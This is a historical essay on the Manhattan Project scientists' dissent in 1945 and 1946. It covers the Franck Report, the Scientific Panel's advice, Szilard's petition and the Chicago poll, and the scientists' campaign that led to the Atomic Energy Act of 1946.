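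The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to renounce the bomb if other nations accepted supervision. If Japan kept fighting, the United States might use it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a named region. The report answered the objection that Congress would want something for its money by noting that the country already held large stocks of poison gas and did not use them.

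All this assumed that an agreement was possible. The Franck Report then argued that if control was going to fail, early use would be an even worse idea. The arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the bomb was first revealed. American factories needed another five or six years to build "a really substantial stockpile", so the United States should keep its rivals uncertain for as long as it could. In that case, even a demonstration might be a mistake.

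Both halves are arguments against a surprise attack, but an optimist should show the bomb to the world instead, and a pessimist should hide it. The advice to hide it is hard to reconcile with the opening argument that secrecy could not last. A few years of delay were still worth having, but a pessimist had to hope that Soviet scientists would not use the time to catch up. Franck and his colleagues conceded in their summary that leaks might start the race anyway, and that secret work might make other countries more suspicious.

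### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima |
| They would need eight to ten years to draw even | In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200 |
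| The United States could have a substantial stockpile in five or six years | It had about 300 weapons in 1950 and more than 400 in 1951 |
| A bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT was ten years away | The Nagasaki bomb, two months later, had a yield of about 21,000 tons |

The forecast of the first Soviet bomb was very accurate. The Interim Committee, after hearing from industrialists on June 1, had put the American lead at three to ten years, according to Gosling. But nobody in Chicago had allowed for the help Soviet physicists got from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

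Whether the Franck Report was right that rivals would catch up within ten years depends on the measure. The Soviet arsenal did not outnumber the American one until the late 1970s. But the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans and about three months after the ten years had ended. By then each country could destroy the other's largest cities, and the report had argued that beyond this point extra bombs would add little safety.

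The Franck Report was also right about uranium. Groves put great faith in buying up the world's ore, and minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian record him saying there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers used captured German uranium and poorer ore, much of it from Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

The Franck Report has so far been wrong about where the arms race would lead. It predicted that the race would probably end in war and that hidden bombs would give the attacker a decisive advantage. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on aircraft and missiles, and built enough of them, some based at sea, for part of each force to survive a first strike. No country has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, though several crises came close.

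The espionage also weakens the pessimistic half of the argument. Stalin's programme had existed since 1943. Hiroshima made him speed it up, and two weeks later he put it under his security chief. American silence would therefore have slowed the programme but not prevented it.

### From Chicago to Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide told him untruthfully that Stimson was out of town, and he had to leave it with an assistant. Compton attached a covering note complaining that the report did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives", or the danger that, if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would bring.

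Byers points out that both complaints were mistaken. Franck and colleagues wrote that the loss of trust might outweigh the American lives saved, and they proposed a demonstration to show the world what the bomb could do. Compton had a fair point about proportion, though, because the Franck Report gave the lives only a few phrases and never estimated how many were at stake. Byers believes Compton wanted to blunt the report, and bases this partly on Compton's assurance to Stimson that the Scientific Panel would deal with it within days. Burr reads Compton's note more kindly, as a statement of doubts from a man who still urged Stimson to study the report.

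Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report. His assistant George Harrison sent him a summary of it on June 26, five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed its decision. Rabinowitch later said he had felt surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall" because scientists could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction.

### The Panel's reply

The Panel met at Los Alamos and answered on June 16 with a three-point paper, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It first advised the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their suggestions on how to cooperate. It then reported that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others stressed the chance to save American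 lives and thought that military use would improve the prospects for peace. The Panel was closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Finally, the four men said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

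The recommendation and the disclaimer are hard to reconcile. The Panel could judge the size of the explosion and the chance that the bomb would fail. Predicting whether a desert explosion would move the Japanese government required political judgment, and deciding whether the alternatives to bombing a city were acceptable required political, military and moral judgment. The alternatives included waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war, continuing the blockade and letting Japan keep its emperor. The four men lacked the information to compare these with using the bomb. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that they had known next to nothing about Japan's military situation and had understood from others that an invasion was inevitable.

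When the four scientists went beyond "we can propose no technical demonstration" and said they saw no acceptable alternative, they lent their authority to a conclusion that their expertise did not support. Their disclaimer can be read as modesty, since officials had asked for an opinion and the Panel warned them not to treat it as expert judgment, but a modest panel could have stopped at the first statement. The scientists were less modest by August 17, when *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) offered their views on national security although the Committee had asked about future research.

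The Franck Report also claimed no authority on national policy, but discussed it for most of its sixteen pages. It asked the country's highest political leaders to weigh the question and set out considerations on both sides for them to examine, whereas the Panel gave its reasons in a paragraph.

On June 21 the Interim Committee repeated its advice to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a war plant among other buildings. It also accepted part of the Panel's first point, recommending that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the Allied conference at Potsdam in July. But Minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the Anglo-American body that oversaw the project, record Stimson saying on July 4 that he had advised Truman to raise the matter only if the mood at the conference was good, and to refuse further details if Stalin pressed him. At Potsdam Truman remarked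 to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and did not mention cooperation. Oppenheimer thought this "was carrying casualness rather far".

The Panel's advice on military use matched what the Committee had already decided, so it probably did not change the outcome. Its proposal to consult the allies would have required a change of policy, and little came of it. The Panel's role resembles what Selznick called formal co-optation, since the four scientists shared responsibility for the decision without much power over it. The resemblance does not prove that their position had changed their views. Compton openly favoured an American-led world police armed with atomic bombs, and Lawrence had suggested a demonstration.

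Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Committee, had second thoughts. He wrote on June 27 that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning, to keep America's standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Bard, a former financier, came closer to the Chicago scientists' position than the four physicists on the Panel did.

### The case for and against a demonstration

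The practical objections to a demonstration were serious. No one had yet tested a bomb, and a public failure might have encouraged Japan to fight on. Groves expected one weapon of each type to be ready in August, according to Burr, so a demonstration would have used up a large part of the early supply. People were dying every day in Japanese-occupied Asia, on Okinawa and under American air raids. Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* notes that a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed some 90,000 people without bringing a surrender. If that raid had not moved Japan's leaders, an explosion on an empty island might not have done so either.

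The events of August partly support the Panel. The destruction of Hiroshima did not by itself bring about Japan's surrender. The emperor first intervened on the night of August 9, after the Soviet Union had attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria and a second bomb had destroyed much of Nagasaki. A harmless explosion would probably have put less pressure on Japan to surrender than Hiroshima did.

Franck and his colleagues wanted a demonstration mainly to protect the chance of an agreement after the war, and they doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will even if dropped on cities. The Panel judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, which is a harder test. A failed demonstration would have used up a bomb and taken some weeks, but the government could still have attacked later. Byers notes that the invasion was not due until November 1, so there was time to try. People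 would still have died in those weeks, but officials could have weighed those deaths against the possible benefit.

It is uncertain whether a demonstration would have helped bring about international control. Before Hiroshima, Stimson and Truman were already treating the bomb as leverage over Moscow. In May Stimson had called it a "master card", and on June 6 the two men agreed that any nuclear partnership would depend on Soviet concessions in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. The historian Martin Sherwin observed that they and the Franck group both expected an attack on Japan to shock the Russians, but drew opposite conclusions. A government that wanted the shock was unlikely to use a demonstration to introduce an offer of shared control. The later talks on international control failed for many reasons, and no one can say how much the surprise attack contributed.

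Szilard later lost interest in the idea of a demonstration. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, he said it had not been the real issue, because forcing a surrender by threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as using violence. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

### What the censor removed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report so the scientists could use it in their campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The censors told him to make eight changes. Wellerstein (2012) traces these changes through the archives in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited, published the altered text that May.

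Some of the changes protected technical secrets. The censors removed references to thorium, a metal whose ores Groves was secretly trying to buy up. They also changed the claim that the bomb was "a million times" more destructive than a German rocket bomb to a thousand times, probably because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes had no technical purpose. The censors deleted the warning that using the bomb on Japan might "easily destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement, and the closing plea to treat its use as a matter of long-range national policy. They also replaced the statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a vaguer phrase about military tactics.

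The censors' list omits some of the alterations. The original put a 20,000-ton bomb ten years in the future, but the edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), says such a bomb may already exist. Whoever made that change removed an error that would have embarrassed the scientists. Readers in 1946 therefore saw a report that was more accurate about the weapon and less blunt about the consequences of using it.

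The censors covered one sentence so thoroughly with ink and typed x's that Wellerstein could not read it until he examined an original copy in 2014. It followed the explanation that American scientists had built the bomb because they feared a German one. The Franck committee warned in the sentence that an early, unannounced attack might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany". Wellerstein is sure of every word except "nascent".

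## The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll, July 1945

Three weeks after James Franck took his committee's report to Washington, Leo Szilard began collecting signatures at the Met Lab for a petition to Truman. His earlier attempts to reach the White House had failed. Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him, and that spring James Byrnes refused to show Truman a memorandum by Szilard, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Then the Army banned telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, which Szilard took to mean that a test was close. He doubted that he could prevent an attack on Japan, but he wanted scientists to put their objections on record before it happened.

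### Two versions of the petition

In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated July 3, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called the bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He also wrote that American aircraft were already bombing Japan with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on English cities.

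The next day, he explained his approach to colleagues at other sites in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945). He wrote that the petition rested on moral grounds alone, because judging whether the bomb was expedient would require a full analysis of the postwar world. He noted that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though protesters could have lost their liberty or their lives, while scientists in Chicago risked only their superiors' displeasure. He thought the few who knew there was a choice to make had a greater duty to speak because the public did not know.

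A second version followed on July 17, the day after the first atomic test. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dropped the passages about ruthlessness and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. He also added paragraphs warning that rival powers with atomic bombs would put American cities in danger of "sudden annihilation", and arguing that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint".

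Arthur Compton told the Army that Szilard had first sought a refusal to use the bomb at all during the war, but had failed to get the signatures. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) argues that Compton misread the July 3 text, which also allowed that the country might re-examine its position if Japan rejected published terms. Kirstein is right about the reasoning in the body of the petition, but he gives too little weight to its closing request, which was for Truman to rule the bomb out for the time being, without conditions. The July 17 signers instead requested a rule that would leave him free to use it once Japan had refused the terms.

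The July 3 text drew 59 signatures and the July 17 text drew 70. A scientist who thought the bomb might be needed to end the war could sign the later text, without having to compare American airmen with German ones while the fighting went on. The new paragraphs also appealed to American security, so Szilard had included some of the arguments from expediency that he had meant to leave out. The signers disagreed about what expediency required. Kirstein reports that Szilard told Compton that some signers wanted the bomb revealed early, because delay would make other countries suspicious, while others wanted to wait until the United States had settled its postwar policy.

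The condition brought in only eleven more signatures, and it was easy to meet. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed the terms. Truman could have argued that he had done what the petition called for. The signers could have replied that the terms were not detailed, because they left out the future of the emperor, and that the threat did not mention an atomic bomb. But the petition had not mentioned the emperor or asked for a warning about the bomb.

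### Who signed

Historians have given very different signature counts for the July 17 petition, partly because the signatures were spread over nine copies. Szilard counted 67, the number on the receipt form filed with his copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). A list in the National Archives has 70 names, including his.

A few signers were prominent, including Eugene Wigner, a physicist; Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's assistant director; and Austin Brues, the head of its biology division. Twenty were junior scientists or research assistants, and at least twelve worked in biology or health. Ten were women. Of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed. It is unclear why Franck did not.

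### Petitions and a counterpetition at Oak Ridge

Wigner carried a copy of the July 3 petition to the Clinton Laboratories, the research centre at Oak Ridge. On July 13 eighteen scientists there endorsed all but its last paragraph. They replaced that paragraph with a request that the United States share with its allies the responsibility for using the bomb, and first give Japan "convincing warnings" that it would use a new weapon if Japan refused to surrender.

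Another 67 people at Oak Ridge signed a different text, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. One of them was Howard Gest, a bacteriology graduate working as a nuclear chemist. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest describes going to the National Archives in 1989 to find the page with his signature. He had always thought of it as Szilard's petition, but the text he had signed called for a demonstration, which neither of Szilard's versions had proposed. Military authorities soon stopped the signing at Oak Ridge on the grounds that the petition implied a usable bomb existed.

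Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition. They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters at the front. They also predicted that the bomb would become an "everyday implement of war", as earlier new weapons had. In a separate letter to Compton on July 16, Parker added that a victory won with the bomb should help tame the "hard-booted Russian ego". Ballantine seems to have had second thoughts. In September he signed a petition that criticized Groves for telling the public that an American monopoly would guarantee victory in a future war.

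### Teller's reply

At Los Alamos the petition went to Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist and old friend of Szilard's, who decided not to circulate it. Teller (1945) explained why in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. A sense of duty could have kept him out of such work but could not have drawn him into it. He thought no "protesting or fiddling with politics" would save the scientists' souls, and that if Szilard convinced him the work was wrong, he should quit rather than protest.

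Szilard had not convinced Teller, who saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely countries at war would use it. Teller thought humanity's slim hope was to abolish war, and that people therefore had to learn what the bomb could do. "Actual combat use might even be the best thing" for teaching them. His main point was that the "accident" of having worked out the bomb should not give scientists a voice in how it was used. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole. The only cause he felt entitled to take up was lifting the secrecy, which he understood would happen when the military situation allowed.

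Teller was right that knowing how to make a bomb gives scientists no authority to decide how a country fights a war, but he was wrong to conclude that they should not speak about it. Szilard had not claimed that authority. His petition asked the president, who had it, to decide in a particular way, and any citizen may do that.

Teller also wanted the people to decide something they could not yet know about. The secrecy would end only after the attack, so Truman and a few advisers would make the choice. In his covering letter Szilard had described the scientists as a sample of the population, and the only part of it able to form an opinion. If the decision ought to rest on popular consent, that is a reason to hear from the few citizens who know about it. Teller did not follow his own rule either, since he gave an opinion in favour of combat use and sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer,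 who was advising the government on that question.

The Atomic Archive's transcription dates Teller's letter to Szilard July 4. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, gives the better-documented date of July 2, from the copy in Oppenheimer's papers. On either date, Teller could not yet have received what Szilard mailed from Chicago on July 4, so he was answering a conversation, as his first line shows. In Wellerstein's transcription, Teller writes that he should "keep working" if Szilard convinced him, but the Atomic Archive's "quit working" fits the surrounding sentences much better.

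Decades later Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by saying that scientists knew too little to apply political pressure. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. Oppenheimer may well have said this, but Teller enclosed a note with Oppenheimer's copy of the letter saying he believed they agreed, "at least in the main points", and the letter does not read as if Teller had just given up a conviction. Some accounts say Oppenheimer banned the petition from the laboratory, but Gest looked into this and concluded that he had only dissuaded Teller. Even so, Oppenheimer was telling a colleague not to get involved within three weeks of signing the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb.

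Teller changed his mind again in his memoirs, written after a long career advocating larger weapons. He now agreed with Szilard that the bomb's makers had a special responsibility, and with Oppenheimer that they knew too little about politics. He wrote that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan. Wellerstein, who takes this idea seriously, notes that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into finding out how it might end the war without bloodshed. The Panel said it could propose no effective demonstration, but nobody had worked on designing one, so its statement is less convincing than it seems.

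### The poll of 150 scientists

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), section chiefs showed members of their groups five options, and each voter chose the one closest to their own view and put its number in an envelope. Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

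| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States, with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
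| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Of the 150 people polled, 124 (83 percent) chose an option that began with some kind of demonstration, and 131 (87 percent) chose one that allowed full use in the end. Both groups include the 108 who wanted a demonstration first but would have accepted full use if Japan still held out.

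Writers on both sides have quoted whichever total suited them. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, reported only the votes for options 1 and 2 when he wrote to Groves on July 25. In a 1987 book he added them and wrote that 61 percent had favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". Three-quarters of those people had voted to give Japan another chance to surrender before full use. In *On July 4, 1945*, Mitchell (2025) makes the opposite mistake when he writes that over 80 percent favoured only a demonstration, since just 11 percent voted to demonstrate the bomb and then withhold it. An official U.S. Army history (1957) reports that about two-thirds wanted a preliminary demonstration, which is somewhat too low. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, does better than most by giving both the 87 percent and the 72 percent who wanted a demonstration followed,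 if necessary, by full use.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody defined "military demonstration". Kirstein points out that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilians nearby, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a whole area, military and civilian. Daniels's wording contrasts it with "full use", which suggests something limited. An official could still have described the bombing of Hiroshima, a city with an army headquarters, as a military demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. If all 69 voters for this option meant an attack that would kill people, 61 percent of the scientists supported attacking first and only 37 percent wanted a harmless demonstration. The results don't show whether they did. When asked for his own view on July 23, Compton said he voted with the majority and that the bomb should be used, "but no more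 drastically than needed to bring surrender".

The poll probably took place on July 12, 1945. The transcription of Daniels's memorandum dates it "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday, and the nearest Thursdays were July 12 and July 19. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the test of July 16, and a typist could easily misread a 2 as an 8. If so, the scientists voted without knowing whether the bomb would work, and five days before the final text of Szilard's petition. Only 19 of the 150 would have kept the bomb out of the war altogether, so a petition against any use would have won little support in Chicago, whether or not Szilard had heard the result.

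### How the petition reached a file

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. On July 19 he gave it to Compton, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for the President so that nobody else would see the names. Compton passed the papers to Nichols on July 24, and Nichols sent them to Groves by military courier. Nichols recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas within "proper channels", and he claimed that the papers as a whole generally supported the existing plans.

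Groves kept the papers until August 1 and then sent them to Stimson's office. Stimson was back from the Potsdam conference by then, but Truman was not. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put the petition in the secret file, and Truman never saw it. Decades later, Gest examined the envelope and found that it had been torn open roughly and had no official receipt marks.

In May 1946, R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's recording secretary, recorded the official reasons for not forwarding the petition to the President. The proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country. The last reason is weak, because Harrison had cabled news of the July test to Stimson at Potsdam within a day. Arneson also treated the presence of four scientists on the Panel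 as a reason not to pass on what the other scientists thought, which is a clearer case of formal co-optation, in Selznick's sense, than anything in the Panel's own advice.

### What happened to the signers

On July 4, the day Szilard assured his colleagues that they could speak without risk to their liberty, Groves was looking for evidence against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) contains Groves's exchange with Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, who had met Szilard in Washington in 1943. Groves asked what the two had discussed. If Szilard had disclosed secrets, Groves might have been able to charge him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government, and had talked mostly about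 how to prevent an arms race.

Army officials also compiled two lists of the signers of the July 17 petition. The lists classed each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition and its signers online, concludes that the Army used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein regards them as a sign of continuing surveillance but finds "no evidence of a post-petition purge". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states that few signers could continue in weapons work, because many could not get a security clearance and others had moral objections, but it gives no numbers.

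The lists show that officials kept track of people for signing a lawful petition, but not that anyone lost a job over it. Thousands of scientists left the project after the war to return to universities, so the signers' departure dates prove little without a comparison with similar people who had not signed. Some signers did well in the establishment. Wigner later served on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Larned Asprey, a junior chemist in 1945, spent most of his career at Los Alamos.

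### Whether earlier delivery could have mattered

Prompt delivery alone would probably have changed nothing. By June 1, a month before Szilard's first version, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb. Truman sailed for Europe a few days after that version was ready, and he had heard similar arguments from people with better access to him. Ralph Bard, who had just resigned as Under Secretary of the Navy, told Truman in person that the blockade had made an invasion unnecessary, according to an article by Alice Kimball Smith that Gest quotes. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. Kirstein writes that Truman may also have seen a letter against the bomb from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project. Gest, who signed the petition because he hoped to keep the bomb away from inhabited cities, agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project's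 momentum was too great to reverse.

Truman may not have understood that the targets were cities. He wrote in his diary on July 25 that he had told Stimson to aim at "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". He may instead have been reassuring himself. But if he had misunderstood the plan, reading the July 3 petition would have corrected him, since it described the bomb as a means of annihilating cities and spoke of destroying Japanese ones. Szilard had removed both phrases by July 17, and the version that Groves held back warned about the future of American cities but never mentioned that the first bombs would fall on Japanese ones.

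Szilard had mainly wanted to put the scientists' opposition on record, which required publishing the petition. After Hiroshima he told the Army that he meant to release it. Groves's office then had it classified as secret again, and an officer wrote to Szilard that Groves presumably feared readers would think there had been dissension in the project. The Atomic Energy Commission did not declassify Szilard's copy until July 1957.

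## The scientists' campaign over who would control atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's scientists could say publicly what they had been building, and they soon formed associations in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), a thesis that draws on the historians Alice Kimball Smith and Jessica Wang, finds that these groups, like the Franck committee, thought only international control could prevent an arms race. The associations kept quiet for two months because the War Department had asked them to. Then, on October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass an atomic energy bill that the associations had not seen.

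### The May-Johnson bill

Kenneth Royall, a War Department official, and William Marbury, a private lawyer, had drafted the bill with the Interim Committee, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (2021). It was named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. A part-time commission would oversee atomic energy, with a full-time administrator and deputy who could be military officers. The commission would have custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and power over research on any scale involving fission or the transmutation of elements, including ordinary university experiments. Breaking a security rule could bring ten years in prison, and passing on information with intent to harm the country could bring thirty.

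May held one day of hearings, on October 9, and heard supporters such as Groves, Bush and Conant. At about the same time, Szilard brought copies of the bill to the Met Lab. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote that people in Chicago expected an Army man as administrator and a Navy man as deputy. Drueding points out that the bill neither required nor barred military officers in these posts. But the Chicago scientists, who had spent the war under the War Department's security rules, were guessing how it would use such wide powers. They were more troubled that the bill referred only vaguely to peaceful uses and made no provision for an international agreement. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said a foreign scientist would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

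On October 11 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, tried to calm the protest. They released a telegram in which they called the bill the result of "well-informed and experienced consideration" and argued that research could not wait for a better one. Oppenheimer also told Congress that a domestic law would give international talks something to build on. Gosling notes that Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The week after the telegram, he admitted to a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill. He said that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and he thought a wise commission could work well with so much freedom. The scientists in Chicago feared that freedom because nothing in the bill guaranteed a wise commission.

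In June the Panel had disclaimed any special competence in political problems, but four months later three of its members vouched for a bill that at least one of them hardly knew. Drueding attributes this to trust, since the three, unlike the younger scientists, had worked with senior officials for years. Anderson, whose confidence in the Panel was shaken, wrote that "these worthy men were duped". According to an unsubstantiated rumour, Groves had described the bill to them aloud and left out the possibility of military control.

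Arthur Compton, the Panel's fourth member, did not sign the telegram, and he criticized the bill's secrecy rules before Congress. But he also disapproved of the protest. He complained to his brother that "our scientific boys" had confused the issue by lobbying congressmen, and he wanted scientists who spoke about politics to make clear that they spoke only as citizens.

Los Alamos was slower to revolt than Chicago or Oak Ridge. According to Drueding, its scientists resented the Army less because they had been free to discuss their work with one another during the war. Oppenheimer also assured them that he was working to improve the bill and that public opposition would do harm.

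The protests led to a second day of hearings on October 18, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Guilty Men*. Truman's adviser John Snyder then gave him a critical analysis of the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. By December the bill was dead in the Senate. In July Groves had kept a petition from the President by holding on to an envelope, but he could not stop the scientists' letters to Congress, where they could speak openly and find allies.

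### Oppenheimer's speech of November 2

Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos that October. On November 2 he spoke to the scientists' association there "as a fellow scientist" and a "fellow worrier about the fix we are in". In the speech, printed as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he explained why they had built the bomb. He listed the familiar reasons, such as fear of the enemy and curiosity, and thought he had given all of them himself at one time or another. But the real reason, he said, was "an organic necessity". He said a scientist "cannot stop such a thing" because scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind at large the greatest possible power to control it.

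Oppenheimer's claim that the work on the bomb was a necessity is a poor account of what happened, because it makes a choice sound unavoidable for scientists. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and Meitner and Rasetti never joined it. The project also gave the power it created to one government, in secret, rather than to mankind at large. A belief in open knowledge can explain why someone would study fission, but not why he would build a weapon for an army.

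He still thought scientists bore responsibility for what came next. He told them that the bomb had changed the nature of the world and involved them perhaps more than any other group. He proposed an interim agreement under which a joint international commission would develop peaceful uses, governments would have to exchange scientists and students, and nobody would make bombs. He also criticized Truman's statements for their "insistent note of unilateral responsibility", when Americans were 140 million people in a world of two billion.

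Yet Oppenheimer expected the government to find the answer. He would not say what particular officials thought, because they had spoken to their advisers in confidence. He asked for "the utmost sympathy" with the people handling the problem, and took the contradictions in Truman's policy as a sign that they understood how hard it was. He singled out Stimson for praise, though Stimson had already left office. He compared the situation to that of Lincoln, whom abolitionists had attacked for putting the Union before the end of slavery. He thought Lincoln had been right, and that a common bond among nations now had to come before even democracy. He did not mention the May-Johnson bill, which he had endorsed three weeks earlier and many in his audience wanted to defeat.

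### The federation and its methods

Delegates from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington by October 31, and they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which began with a small office and one secretary and soon became part of a broader Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at the office that November were 35 or older. The members of the Scientific Panel did not join.

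*A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history, sums up the scientists' message as that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defence existed, and an arms race would probably destroy civilization. They visited congressmen, taught senators physics, and worked through much larger groups, such as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. In December 1945 the Chicago association launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. Its circulation reached about 16,000 within a year. *One World or None*, a one-dollar book of essays by scientists and others, appeared in March 1946 and sold nearly 100,000 copies. In one chapter Philip Morrison, who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, described the same bomb falling on New York, because he thought Americans would find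 that easier to imagine.

### What the Atomic Energy Act gave the scientists

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a special committee on atomic energy, introduced a bill that met nearly all the scientists' objections. A Federation witness told his committee in January 1946 that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported it. Congress amended it heavily before Truman signed it on August 1.

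| | May-Johnson bill | McMahon's original bill | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission; administrator and deputy could be officers | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
| Military role | No firm limit | No formal liaison | Military Liaison Committee |
| Information | The commission could restrict what it chose | Open unless the commission restricted it | Secret unless the commission released it |
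| Heaviest penalty for passing secrets | 30 years in prison | No harsher than the Espionage Act | Death |

The main reason for the changes was news from Canada. On February 16 the public learned that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters supporting McMahon's bill nearly stopped. Groves said that "irresponsible scientists" had leaked more about the bomb through loose talk in four weeks than had leaked in the whole war. In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to everything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, and helped Vandenberg rewrite the proposal to limit the board to military applications. In April the section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The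 Federation's leaders set aside their objections because they feared that delay would bring something worse.

The scientists won on civilian control. The Act put five civilians, answerable to the President, in charge of the whole programme, and a joint committee of the two houses removed a House amendment that would have put military officers among them. The scientists had also campaigned against secrecy, but the Act's secrecy rules were stricter than those in the bill they had defeated. The Act even stopped the exchange of atomic information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

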